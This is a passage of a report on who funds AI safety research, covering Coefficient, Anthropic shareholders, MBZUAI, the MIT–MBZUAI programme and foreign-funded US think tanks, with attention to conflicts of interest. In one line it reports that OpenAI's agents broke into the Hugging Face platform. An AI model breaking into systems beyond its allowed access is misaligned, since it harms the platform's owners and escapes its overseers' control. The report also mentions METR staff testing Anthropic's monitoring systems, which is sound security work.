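Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, gives a fuller account of its donations. Its *Funders* lists the date and purpose of every donation of $70,000 or more, and the amount of all but one. Coefficient gave about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts. Epoch AI is thus about as dependent on one funder as FAR.AI appears to be, but readers can learn this from Epoch AI itself rather than from a third-party website. It discloses less about its contracts, naming clients such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but not what they paid.

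### From shares to grants

The indirect route has four steps.

1. A state fund buys shares in an AI developer. The developers and the funds have announced many of these purchases.
2. The share price rises. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing in November 2026. Nobody has measured how much of that rise the state funds caused.
3. Founders, early investors or staff sell shares or give them away. Some of these transfers are public, usually without the details.
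4. A grantmaker pays a nonprofit. Coefficient's grants to FAR.AI and Redwood are on record.

The evidence is weakest between the third and fourth steps. Grantmakers with several sources of wealth do not normally say which one paid for a grant, and none of these records links a particular grant to the sale of particular shares.

Coefficient matters most because it is by far the biggest funder in the field, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, an overview for donors. It grew out of the philanthropy of Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its 2025 giving at more than $1 billion. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that donors other than the couple provided over $200 million of that year's money.

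Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, joining its $124 million round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The transfer removes their chance of personal profit from the shares, but they keep a philanthropic interest in the price, since a higher one means more money to give away. The couple and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI.

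Forbes valued the couple's Anthropic stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. If Forbes used the valuation from Anthropic's September round, the stake was about 0.27% of the company and would be worth up to $4 billion at the listing price. A later Forbes estimate set the upper limit at 0.8%, or $12 billion at that price. Either amount is large compared with the couple's other wealth, which Forbes put at about $11 billion held by Moskovitz and $10 billion held by their foundation.

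Most of what Coefficient has given so far nevertheless came from Facebook. It made the FAR.AI and Redwood grants more than a year and about a year, respectively, before Anthropic's listing, when Anthropic's shares were much harder to sell, so Facebook money probably paid for them too. However, rising valuations can affect grants before anyone sells a share, because donors can spend gains they expect but haven't yet received. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to AI progress, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. That month Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, explaining that it expected considerably more funding for such work in the future.

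Tallinn led the same 2021 round in Anthropic. He funds safety researchers through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and direct gifts, such as $600,000 to Epoch AI in January 2025. His fortune began with Skype and he has since had other investments, so the public record does not show how much of his giving depends on Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff may soon give more than either. The seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the listing price. The company matches employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5% of its own stock into a charitable fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change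 that?* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct connection to state money. This nonprofit controls OpenAI and held about a quarter of the company after a restructuring in 2025. Its wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn have separate fortunes. MGX co-led OpenAI's 2026 financing, so it probably helped set the share price that determines the foundation's wealth on paper. The foundation funds work on "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, but its shares are harder to turn into grants while OpenAI remains private.

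*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), published by the technology site The Next Web, discusses these future gifts. It starts from an estimate that wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a figure Berger had given in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The estimate comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who projected $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would mean $37 billion in annual giving.

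Stan calls this a projection, not a commitment. It covers all causes, and global health or animal welfare may get much more of the money than AI safety. Stan also assumed that both companies would list in 2026, but only Anthropic has.

### How much of a grant is state money?

Suppose an early employee owns shares worth $10 million. The company raises a new round, with 5% of the cash from state funds, at a price that makes her shares worth $25 million. She later sells some to a private investor and gives $2 million to a safety nonprofit.

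None of the states' cash reached the nonprofit. The state funds bought new shares from the company, which spent the money on computing, and a private investor paid the employee.

A rougher method attributes 5% of her $15 million gain, or $750,000, to the state funds. That is 3% of the value of her shares, so the method also attributes 3% of her gift, or $60,000, to them. The method is simple but weakly justified, because an investor's share of the cash in a round does not measure its effect on the price.

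The better question is what her shares would have been worth if the state funds had not invested. The answers below assume that she would give away 8% of her wealth whatever the shares were worth.

| Without the state funds | Value of her shares | Gift | Part of the $2 million due to the state funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other investors pay the same price | $25 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Other investors pay slightly less | $24 million | $1.92 million | $80,000 |
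| The company loses an investor that had pushed up the price | $20 million | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| The round fails and the old price holds | $10 million | $800,000 | $1.2 million |

The state funds supply 5% of the cash in every row, but their effect on the gift ranges from zero to more than half of it. The effect could be even larger if a failed round also scared other investors.

The first two rows look most realistic for Anthropic, since it had plenty of other investors and tried to avoid relying on any one of them. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that, by design, no venture capital firm owns more than 2% of the company. Singapore's GIC may have mattered more than the Gulf funds, since it co-led two funding rounds and lead investors usually negotiate the price. The estimate would also rise if it included state money invested through private investment firms,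 whose backers often include sovereign wealth funds.

Anthropic's listing is an exception to the answer of zero. The founders sold about 2.4% of the shares on offer, and MGX was among the buyers. If each buyer's cash is divided in proportion to the shares sold, about $24 million of every $1 billion that MGX spent went to the founders, who have promised most of their wealth to charity. This calculation does not identify an actual payment from Abu Dhabi to a nonprofit. Employees' sale of shares in February may have been another exception, depending on who bought them.

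### Is the link too thin to matter?

One could reasonably object that the indirect link is far-fetched. A state fund that buys shares in Anthropic has no say over its employees' donations and cannot cancel a grant. Ordinary savers also own shares in Google and Amazon, which own much more of Anthropic than any state does, so the same reasoning would make a retired teacher whose pension fund holds those shares an indirect funder of AI safety research.

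This is largely right about state influence. A funder can influence a nonprofit only if it can reward or punish the nonprofit, or if the nonprofit believes it can. MGX could hurt FAR.AI through this route only by driving down the price of Anthropic's shares, and MGX would lose far more than FAR.AI if it did.

Business relationships could also plausibly put pressure on donors. A founder who hoped to raise money from Abu Dhabi, for example, might avoid donating to a group that criticised its government, whether or not a state had raised the value of the shares. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

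Even a small percentage of a very large fortune can be a lot of money. If state investment accounted for 1% of the value of the founders' pledge, its share would be $1.1 billion, more than half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expected to give in 2026. A state can therefore add noticeably to the money available for safety research without gaining any say over it.

### The interest in high valuations

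The safety nonprofits' finances would hardly change if every state fund sold its shares in AI companies to private investors at the same price, because the nonprofits would still depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with those companies. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and this worry is better supported by evidence than the worry about Gulf influence. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million, and Redwood then helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Berger told Smith that such groups clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

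It is less clear how much this should bother a researcher. If a safety report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $11 billion, but any one nonprofit would lose only a little, perhaps years later. Its director has a more immediate reason to worry about offending donors who work at the company and believe in it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer reported the accusation and disclosed that Coefficient is its own main funder. Coefficient could have turned PauseAI US down for other reasons, such as doubts about its methods, and Berger denies that his organisation is "the Anthropic Foundation".

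State and donor interests also differ on some questions, which makes it possible to tell them apart. Gulf states and donors with Anthropic shares both gain when AI companies are worth more, so a nonprofit's leniency toward Anthropic would be poor evidence of Gulf influence. Chip exports to the UAE are a better test because Abu Dhabi wants them, while a donor with Anthropic shares has no clear reason to, and Anthropic itself opposed large data centres in the Gulf. If a grantee changed its position on exports after taking money from such donors, the change would need an explanation other than their shareholdings.

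The concern about valuations has led to a public dispute over METR. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through Coefficient and his foundation, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claims without checking them. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Berger wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient.

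The allegation is only partly documented. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic, but METR does not name Coefficient or his foundation among its supporters. A funding link is possible, because METR's list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, but it is unproven. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

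METR has tightened its rules on gifts from AI companies' employees. In an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR would accept such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its total funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a leading AI company makes or directs. That rule covers Anthropic's staff but not its early outside investors, such as Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to METR. The AI companies also give METR extensive free use of their models, which Barnes listed as another conflicting incentive. This access is harder to give up than donations because METR can't test a model without it.

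Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Government funding would reduce evaluators' dependence on Anthropic and on donors who own its shares, but make them depend on a state that may have its own reasons to want the company to succeed.

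## State-funded universities and joint research programmes

A government can fund university research on AI by founding a university and covering its costs, as Abu Dhabi does with MBZUAI. It can also pay for projects at an established university abroad, as MBZUAI has done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since October 2025. A state chooses who runs a university it founds, but its influence at a university abroad depends largely on the contract it negotiates.

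### MBZUAI's money and board

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then the ruler of Abu Dhabi, created MBZUAI by a law published in *The Official Gazette* (2019) of the Abu Dhabi government. Under the law, the government gives the university an annual appropriation, and Abu Dhabi's cabinet, the Executive Council, approves its budget. The council's chairman appoints the trustees to renewable three-year terms and, on their recommendation, the president. The trustees approve research policies and must keep the university's strategy in line with the policy of Abu Dhabi and the UAE. None of the law's 13 articles mentions academic freedom.

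In addition to its state money, MBZUAI can take grants from companies and individuals that are restricted to particular research outside its approved budget. Fees probably bring in little, because the university offers its degrees on full scholarships, according to MBZUAI's *Our university*. It grew from nearly 400 students and 80 faculty members in February 2025, according to Sifted's *How the ‘Stanford of the Middle East’ is attracting top European researchers* (2025), to more than 650 students and 128 faculty by November, according to MBZUAI (2025).

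The state is also a customer of MBZUAI, which describes itself as a "strategic think tank for the public and private sectors" that helps advance the government's priorities. In May 2026 the university agreed to train federal employees to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision (MBZUAI, 2026). It also has a centre with the World Economic Forum.

In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon, as chair of Abu Dhabi's AI council, replaced most of MBZUAI's board and made Khaldoon Al Mubarak its chair. MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) lists nine trustees. Six of them held posts in Abu Dhabi's government, G42 or MGX, according to the biographies in Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. They included Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its chief lawyer, who both also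 sat on MGX's board. Four of the five members of MGX's board became trustees of the university. The other three trustees were MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing; Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD; and Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.

G42 and MBZUAI also build models together. G42's research arm and the university developed Nanda, an open-source Hindi language model, under an agreement between the UAE and India.

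MBZUAI's president answers to a board that includes G42's chief executive and chief lawyer, which would create a conflict of interest if a researcher at the university found a dangerous flaw in a G42 model. Those two could recuse themselves from any decision about the finding, but Al Mubarak is also a G42 director, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chose the board, chairs G42.

### How much autonomy the researchers have

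Asked about Chinese influence in MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing said the university had operated since his appointment with "full autonomy and freedom to conduct cutting-edge research". He denied any engagement with the Chinese government over the university's policy, partnerships or sponsorship, and credited the UAE government's "full sponsorship". American officials had worried about G42's ties to China, and the Washington Institute notes that the White House reportedly raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023.

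The university does not legally have "full autonomy", because the government controls its budget and appoints its board and president. According to MBZUAI's *Leading with purpose*, the president manages the university under the trustees' direction and supervision. Xing also said that strict conflict-of-interest policies stopped trustees' outside ties from affecting their work, but he was speaking of the previous board, which had fewer links to G42 and MGX.

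The claim is more plausible as a description of daily research. Sifted reports that senior staff get research money up to a cap without writing grant proposals, and may spend it as they like. Such a professor can have more freedom to choose a topic than one in Europe or America who, in Xing's example, writes 20 proposals to win one grant. But that freedom lasts only as long as the job, and by law the university sets its own rules on dismissal, subject to the Executive Council's approval.

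Evidence from outside MBZUAI is much less reassuring about academics' freedom to discuss some subjects. In 2015 the UAE refused entry to Andrew Ross, a New York University professor who had criticised the treatment of migrant workers there, even though the emirate of Abu Dhabi pays for his university's campus in the city. In 2017 a UAE court sentenced Nasser bin Ghaith, an economist who had taught at the Sorbonne's Abu Dhabi branch, to ten years in prison over social media posts. In 2018 another court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been interviewing people about the country's security policy, to life in prison for spying. The UAE's president pardoned him within days, but officials still insisted that he was a spy.

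None of these men worked at MBZUAI or studied computer science. Their cases are weak evidence about the freedom of researchers who model proteins or build robots, as many at the university do. The cases are more relevant to AI safety research on surveillance, censorship and the use of AI by police and armies. A foreign researcher in Abu Dhabi could reasonably decide to avoid those subjects without being told to. Such a decision would leave no record, so the university's list of publications cannot show how often this happens.

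MBZUAI staff publish safety research. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), which they wrote with colleagues in Melbourne, is a set of more than 900 questions that a responsible language model should refuse to answer. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) extended the approach to the Arab world and scores answers on controversial topics from both a government's and an opposition's point of view. This is some evidence that researchers there can do work that touches on political subjects, though the dataset does not examine how the UAE itself uses AI.

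Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) also develops AI models. In May 2025 it launched its Institute of Foundation Models, which researches large general-purpose AI models and has sites in Silicon Valley, Paris and Abu Dhabi. Safety researchers at MBZUAI may therefore have to judge models that their employer built, as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI do, though those at MBZUAI probably have less of their own money at stake.

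### KAUST and NEOM

Saudi Arabia's nearest equivalent is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). It agreed with NEOM, the planned city that PIF owns, to set up a research centre on the KAUST campus. GCC AI Research's *KAUST and NEOM establish Center of Excellence*, a short summary of the announcement, lists the topics as sustainable energy, urban planning, agriculture, seismology, desalination, AI, big data and sensors, but not AI safety. The agreement shows what the two planned to study, but not what the centre later produced or how long it lasted.

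A ministry may fund research for prestige, but a development project such as NEOM needs water, power and safe ground to build on, so it has good reason to want accurate answers about desalination and earthquakes. A conflict of interest arises when an accurate answer would stop construction. A seismologist who advised against a site would be giving unwelcome advice to the body that paid for the study, and both the university and the project depend on the same state. An engineer who assessed whether NEOM's cameras and sensors intruded on residents' privacy would face the same conflict and a harder task, because privacy is more difficult to measure than an earthquake fault.

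KAUST has since organised more of its research around national goals. According to the same site, it launched four centres to match Vision 2030, the Saudi economic plan, including one on generative AI.

### The MIT–MBZUAI programme

MIT's computing college and MBZUAI launched a five-year research programme in October 2025. The MIT News article *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration* describes it as "supported by MBZUAI", so state money from Abu Dhabi almost certainly pays for research at MIT. The programme funds several joint projects a year in scientific discovery, "human thriving" and the health of the planet. Philip Isola directs it at MIT and Le Song at MBZUAI.

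A steering committee with members from MBZUAI and MIT chooses the projects, and each project has one lead researcher from each university. MIT's announcement describes the findings as "openly publishable". *MBZUAI, MIT launch joint AI research programme*, in Middle East AI News, mentions digital health, robots, efficient computing and models of human biology as specific priorities. Both universities promise that the work will be responsible, but neither names AI safety as a research area.

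The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge MBZUAI's influence:

- how much MBZUAI pays, though American universities have to report large foreign gifts and contracts to their government;
- who sits on the steering committee, how it votes and which proposals it has turned down;
- whether MBZUAI may read papers before publication, and for how long;
- who owns software, data and inventions;
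- who can end the agreement, and on what terms.

Rus has a possible conflict of interest of her own, because she runs a large laboratory at MIT and is a trustee of the university that pays for the programme. The announcement does not mention her, and she may have had nothing to do with the programme. If she took part in decisions about it at either university, the usual remedy would have been recusal.

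MIT has a review procedure for risky foreign projects, but Emirati money does not automatically trigger it. The procedure covers all engagements with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, plus "selected other" ones, according to a diagram from MIT (2024). MIT explains that a staff committee examines each project and advises the vice provost for international activities to let it proceed or, if serious risks remain, to refer it to a group of senior administrators. A faculty committee reviews a small number of cases. It is not public whether the MBZUAI programme went through any of these reviews.

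Other links between MBZUAI and foreign universities are smaller or less well documented. In October 2026 MBZUAI placed an Emirati biologist at Oxford for two years to work on AI and living cells, according to WAM's *MBZUAI places first RAIS Fellow at Oxford* (2026). Such a placement gives the funder very little say over what anyone else at Oxford studies. Middle East AI News reports that MBZUAI has "deepened collaboration" with the École Polytechnique, near Paris, on language models and AI safety. The safety work would make this the most relevant partnership, but the evidence for it is one line in an article that its publisher wrote with help from AI, with no mention of a project, a paper or a sum. There is firmer evidence of a staff link, since Eric Moulines, a statistician from the École Polytechnique, has joined MBZUAI's faculty.

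### MIT's review of its Saudi ties

MIT had publicly debated Gulf money seven years before it signed with MBZUAI. In October 2018, Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist and critic of the Saudi government, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. One of the leading participants in the killing had visited MIT that March in Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's entourage. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, asked Richard Lester, the associate provost for international activities, to review the university's Saudi ties.

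*Review and Reassessment of MIT's Relationships with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Lester, 2019) published figures that MIT normally keeps private. Saudi Aramco paid MIT about $5 million a year, the national science agency KACST about $2.4 million, and the majority state-owned chemicals company SABIC about $0.5 million. Ending all paid work with Saudi state bodies and universities would have cut MIT's operating budget by roughly 0.2%. *Report and Recommendations* (Lester, 2018) attributes 44% of MIT's Saudi-funded spending to gifts, most of them private, and 52% to sponsored research.

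Lester's report and the comments on it contain five main options.

| Option | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| End all ties with Saudi state bodies | MIT's name lends the government respectability | Unlikely to change Saudi policy; overrides the professors involved |
| Take money for Saudi students but not for research | Education helps individuals more than the state | The same state agency pays for both |
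| Keep current projects and start no new ones | Protects students in the middle of their work | Existing projects carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Refuse only military and surveillance research | Aims at the work most likely to do harm | Leaves the association with the government in place |
| Let each professor decide about current projects | Respects academic freedom | The person who decides also receives the money |

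The two sides disagreed most about whether engagement did any good. Lester argued that the sponsors had no known role in the killing and that their money educated Saudi scientists, including 27 women whom MIT hosted on research fellowships. A commenter who grew up in East Germany replied that prestigious programmes in such states mainly benefit opportunists, who then help keep the system in place. Others wrote that nobody could separate a Saudi state agency from the crown prince. Lester thought a break would hardly affect Saudi policy, but admitted that this was as speculative as his critics' belief that it would.

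A group of MIT philosophers objected to the method itself, arguing that human rights violations have a special moral weight that other kinds of gains cannot offset. Lester replied with the example of a repressive government proposing a project that could do a lot to limit climate change. He wrote that some people would accept and others would refuse, but everyone would have to weigh the project's benefits against the government's repression. The example shows that the choice can be hard, but it does less to justify accepting money for research on oil reservoirs, which Aramco also funded at MIT.

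Of the 42 MIT faculty members who commented, 24 strongly opposed continuing relations with the Saudi government and seven more leaned that way. About 76% of the other commenters took the same side. However, only 123 people commented, and people who object are more likely to write in, so the figures are not a reliable measure of opinion across MIT.

Reif accepted Lester's recommendations. In *MIT and Saudi engagement* (Reif, 2019), he condemned the killing and let professors continue their projects if they wished. MIT also ruled out large operations inside Saudi Arabia for the time being and had already stopped considering a tie with NEOM. No professor had asked to withdraw from a Saudi project, according to *Reif decides that MIT will not sever ties with Saudi Arabia* (2019) in The Tech, the student newspaper. An open letter in The Tech (2019) later urged MIT's governing board to reconsider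 and estimated that MIT still received about $8 million a year from Saudi state sources.

Lester presented the 0.2% as proof that money was not driving his advice. That is convincing for MIT as a whole but not for the professors, because, as he acknowledged, the money was important to many of them and their students, and losing it would have disrupted their research. MIT let the professors decide whether to continue current projects, even though they had the largest secondary interest in the answer. It had a respectable reason, since administrators who can cancel research for political reasons can also do so for bad ones. But the fact that no professor withdrew is weak evidence that the projects were harmless. Renewals and new projects were checked more strongly, because faculty and administrators outside the project had to review them.

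### What the contract has to settle

Under MIT's standing rules, Lester wrote, sponsors have no right to influence how researchers do the work or what they find, and researchers may publish their results. These rules exclude the crudest kinds of interference but leave several issues open. A hypothetical project shows why those issues matter.

Suppose a Gulf state's university pays for a joint programme at an American one. Two professors, one from each, propose a three-year, $1.5 million project. They want to measure how well AI models can pick out a government's critics from millions of private messages, and then train models to refuse such work. The measurement requires them to build a working detector first.

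The steering committee has six members, three from each university, and a project needs four votes. The funder's three members can therefore block any project, and the committee need not give a reason. The right to publish does not help here, because a blocked project has no results. This makes topic choice the most important contract term for research that could embarrass the funder. A better contract would let the funder set broad subject areas and have outside reviewers rank the proposals. One merit of the four-vote rule is that the American members can also block a project to make the detector more accurate for the police.

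Even if the committee approves the project, the sponsor's review period can determine whether the findings appear in time to be useful. Universities often let sponsors read a paper before publication to look for patentable inventions or confidential data. Suppose the team finishes on 1 March and the Gulf state's interior ministry will choose a supplier of surveillance software on 15 April. With a 30-day review, the paper can appear on 31 March, while ministers and journalists can still use it. With a 90-day review, it appears on 30 May, after the ministry has signed with a supplier. Research under either review period can be described as "openly publishable", but a contract that requires the sponsor's approval, with no time limit, amounts to a veto.

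Joint authorship can delay publication even if the contract doesn't mention it. By academic custom, every author has to approve a paper before publication. If a Gulf professor whose employer funds the work gets nervous and stops answering emails, the American co-author lacks the approval needed to publish. The contract could let each side publish its own part of the work alone after a fixed period.

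Ownership of the detector matters because whoever owns the software, or has a licence to use it, can run it on real messages, even if the paper warns against this kind of surveillance. Making it fully open wouldn't help, since any interior ministry could then download it. The safest arrangement would be for the American university to own the detector, keep the working version private and license it only for testing safeguards. MIT's *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024) asks whether others could use research outcomes to infringe political, civil or human rights in the foreign country. The detector clearly fails that test, but the training method for refusals passes it, so a single answer for the whole project would be wrong.

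If the funder of this $500,000-a-year project can withdraw on 30 days' notice and does so after a critical first paper, the team loses $1 million and its doctoral students may lose their salaries. The team knows this while it is writing the paper. Lester recommended that MIT's new contracts with foreign governments give it broad termination rights, so that it could leave at once if, say, the state arrested a researcher. The Tech noted that he had not considered what such rights would cost. A university would also find them hard to use if leaving put its own students out of work. The contract should therefore oblige the funder to pay salaries until the project's planned end, whichever side withdraws, and should keep the right to publish in force afterwards.

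One commenter on the Saudi review would have accepted research money for everything except military and surveillance work. That rule would have kept the funder from getting the detector, but it would also have stopped the professors from learning how to make AI models refuse.

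## Think tanks that advise on AI and take government money

Think tanks turn research into advice for officials, so funding one brings a government closer to policy decisions than funding a university laboratory does. One such decision is how many advanced AI chips American companies may sell to the Gulf. The UAE, which wants those chips, has given American think tanks about $20 million since 2019, more than any other foreign government, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. Responsible Statecraft is the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint.

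### What a government can buy

General support is money for a think tank as a whole rather than for work on a particular topic. It pays salaries and rent, and helps sustain a group of experts who know the funder's region and will probably take calls from the funder's ambassador. The Middle East Institute's *2021 Contributors* (2024) lists the UAE embassy as the largest donor, at $1.76 million, almost nine times the next-largest gift, $200,000 from an American subsidiary of Saudi Aramco. The list doesn't give the purpose of each gift, so some of this money may have paid for particular projects.

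A restricted grant lets a funder choose what a think tank studies. *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* (Lipton, Williams and Confessore, 2014), a New York Times investigation, described how this worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Its president, John Hamre, said he had never heard of the "High North", Norway's name for the Arctic, until Norway invited him to a presentation on it. Norway then paid for an Arctic programme at CSIS. In 2013 the centre's scholars urged a larger American military presence in the region, as Norway wanted. They may have been right, but CSIS might not have studied the question without Norway's money.

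Paying for events and travel gains a government the attention of influential people. In 2007 the UAE turned to CSIS after members of Congress objected to its plan to buy control of terminals at several American ports. The UAE paid for a lecture series on the strategic importance of the Gulf and for yearly trips on which dozens of American security experts met Gulf officials. It also gave more than $1 million towards the centre's new headquarters.

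A state-owned company can also join a think tank's corporate programme on the same terms as a private firm. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, advertises its corporate partnerships as "highly collaborative efforts" that go beyond sponsorship. Readers who see an oil company on a donor list may not realise that a government owns it.

Arms sellers often promise to invest in the buyer's economy, a promise known as an offset. The Intercept's *Weapons Money Intended for Economic Development Being Secretly Diverted to Lobbying* (2017) reported that the UAE accepted offsets as cash and passed some of it to the Middle East Institute, an American think tank. The institute's president and chairman did not respond to the reporters. If the report is right, some of the institute's Emirati funding originally came from an American arms company.

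### How much governments pay

The Quincy Institute runs the Think Tank Funding Tracker, a public database of donations to American foreign policy think tanks. The institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* reports that the latest edition covers 75 think tanks and records more than $25 million from foreign governments in 2024.

| Government | Recorded donations, 2024 |
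|---|---|
| Canada | $4.4 million |
| UAE | $3.1 million |
| Japan | $3.1 million |
| United Kingdom | $2.8 million |
| Qatar | More than $1.2 million |
| Saudi Arabia | $620,000 |

The three Gulf states together gave about a fifth of the total. In the five years to 2023 the UAE gave $16.7 million, Britain $15.5 million and Qatar $9.1 million, according to the Quincy Institute (2025). The Center for International Policy (2020) had earlier counted more than $174 million in foreign funding for leading American think tanks, and the largest donors were Norway, Britain and the UAE. The Gulf states are major funders, but democracies allied to the United States also spend heavily.

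Quincy's researchers count only funding that think tanks publish or tell them about. Where a think tank gives a range, they use the lower end, so a gift listed as $100,000 to $250,000 adds $100,000 to the total. The Think Tank Funding Tracker's *About* says they leave out anything revealed by journalists or leaks. This excludes some very large sums, such as the secret $20 million gift from the UAE to the Middle East Institute that The Intercept (2017) reported. That gift is about as much as the tracker records from the UAE to all 75 think tanks since 2019.

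Thirty of the 75 think tanks disclose no donors, so every funding total is a minimum, though some or all of those 30 may take no foreign money. Responsible Statecraft named the America First Policy Institute among them, and the institute replied that it accepts no money from companies, governments or foreign entities.

The tracker also awards up to five stars for openness. A think tank gets one star each for publishing a donor list, updating it every year, and naming everyone who gives $10,000 or more, and two stars for stating exact amounts. The criteria don't cover the purpose or conditions of a gift, so a think tank could earn all five stars without revealing that a ministry had paid for a particular report.

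For AI policy, the biggest gap in Quincy's count is in company money. Quincy counts money from foreign governments and the companies they own or control, the American government, and large Pentagon contractors. A chipmaker that stands to sell billions of dollars' worth of hardware to the Gulf is outside those categories unless it is also a large Pentagon contractor. G42, a private company with close ties to the state, is also hard to classify.

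Quincy has its own funders and cause. Responsible Statecraft (2021) disclosed that it had received money from the Charles Koch Foundation. Quincy's donation figures come from the think tanks' own records, so its politics affect the figures less than they affect how it interprets them. When Quincy released the 2024 totals, it suggested that they "might explain" why so many think tanks had supported the American war on Iran. But the three pro-war think tanks it singled out for secrecy don't publish their donors' names, so the tracker contains no evidence about who funds them.

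### Norway's contract and Qatar's gift

The 2014 Times investigation found that foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and officials had given or committed at least $92 million to 28 American research organisations over four years. Its best evidence was about Norway, whose open-records law let the reporters obtain contracts and emails.

Norway's foreign ministry agreed to pay the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, $5 million. Under the project documents, the centre was to persuade American officials to double spending on protecting foreign forests, to $500 million a year. The centre helped arrange a meeting at the Treasury and got wording from its Norwegian-funded research into a report by a White House advisory commission. When reporters showed emails about this work to Todd Moss, the centre's chief operating officer, he promised to consult lawyers about whether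 it should have registered as a foreign agent.

The contract is enough to prove that Norway's government paid for advocacy of a stated policy, though the policy may have been a good one. Norway is a democracy that many environmentalists admire for its work on forests, yet it asked for more explicit lobbying than the reporters documented from the Gulf.

In 2013 Qatar agreed to give the Brookings Institution $14.8 million over four years, partly for a branch in Doha. Qatar's foreign ministry had announced in 2012 that the branch would reflect "the bright image of Qatar" in the international media. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow there, said he was told at his job interview not to criticise the Qatari government in his papers.

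Brookings replied that strict policies protected its scholars from funders. It pointed to reports from the Doha centre that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticised its support for militants in Syria. Those reports are the clearest case here of a Gulf-funded institution publishing work against its funder's interests. They do not disprove Ali's account, since a centre may tolerate criticism from some scholars and warn off others, or change its practice over time. The ministry's announcement is evidence of what Qatar hoped to get for its money, but Qatar may have received less.

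Brookings accused the Times of "major omissions, distortions, and errors" in a statement quoted in KQED's *U.S. Think Tanks Influenced by Foreign Governments?* (2014). Its president, Strobe Talbott, argued in The New Republic's *Think Tanks Should Take Money From Foreign Governments* that think tanks need donors because they have no tuition fees or ticket sales. He wrote that Brookings avoided contract research for governments and relied on gifts with no conditions attached, and that a think tank should never accept money on condition that it reaches the answer the donor wants.

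Talbott's rule against conditions on funding would forbid a contract like Norway's with the Center for Global Development, but it does less to prevent self-censorship that no contract requires. One Brookings scholar told the Times that a donor with apparent ties to the Turkish government had suspended its support after a colleague criticised Turkey, and that the lasting effect was self-censorship. The scholar spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check the account.

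Hamre said that he represented nobody and never went to officials on a donor's behalf. A CSIS spokesman said that its agreements with governments gave scholars the final say over their positions, then acknowledged that some agreements lacked a clause saying so.

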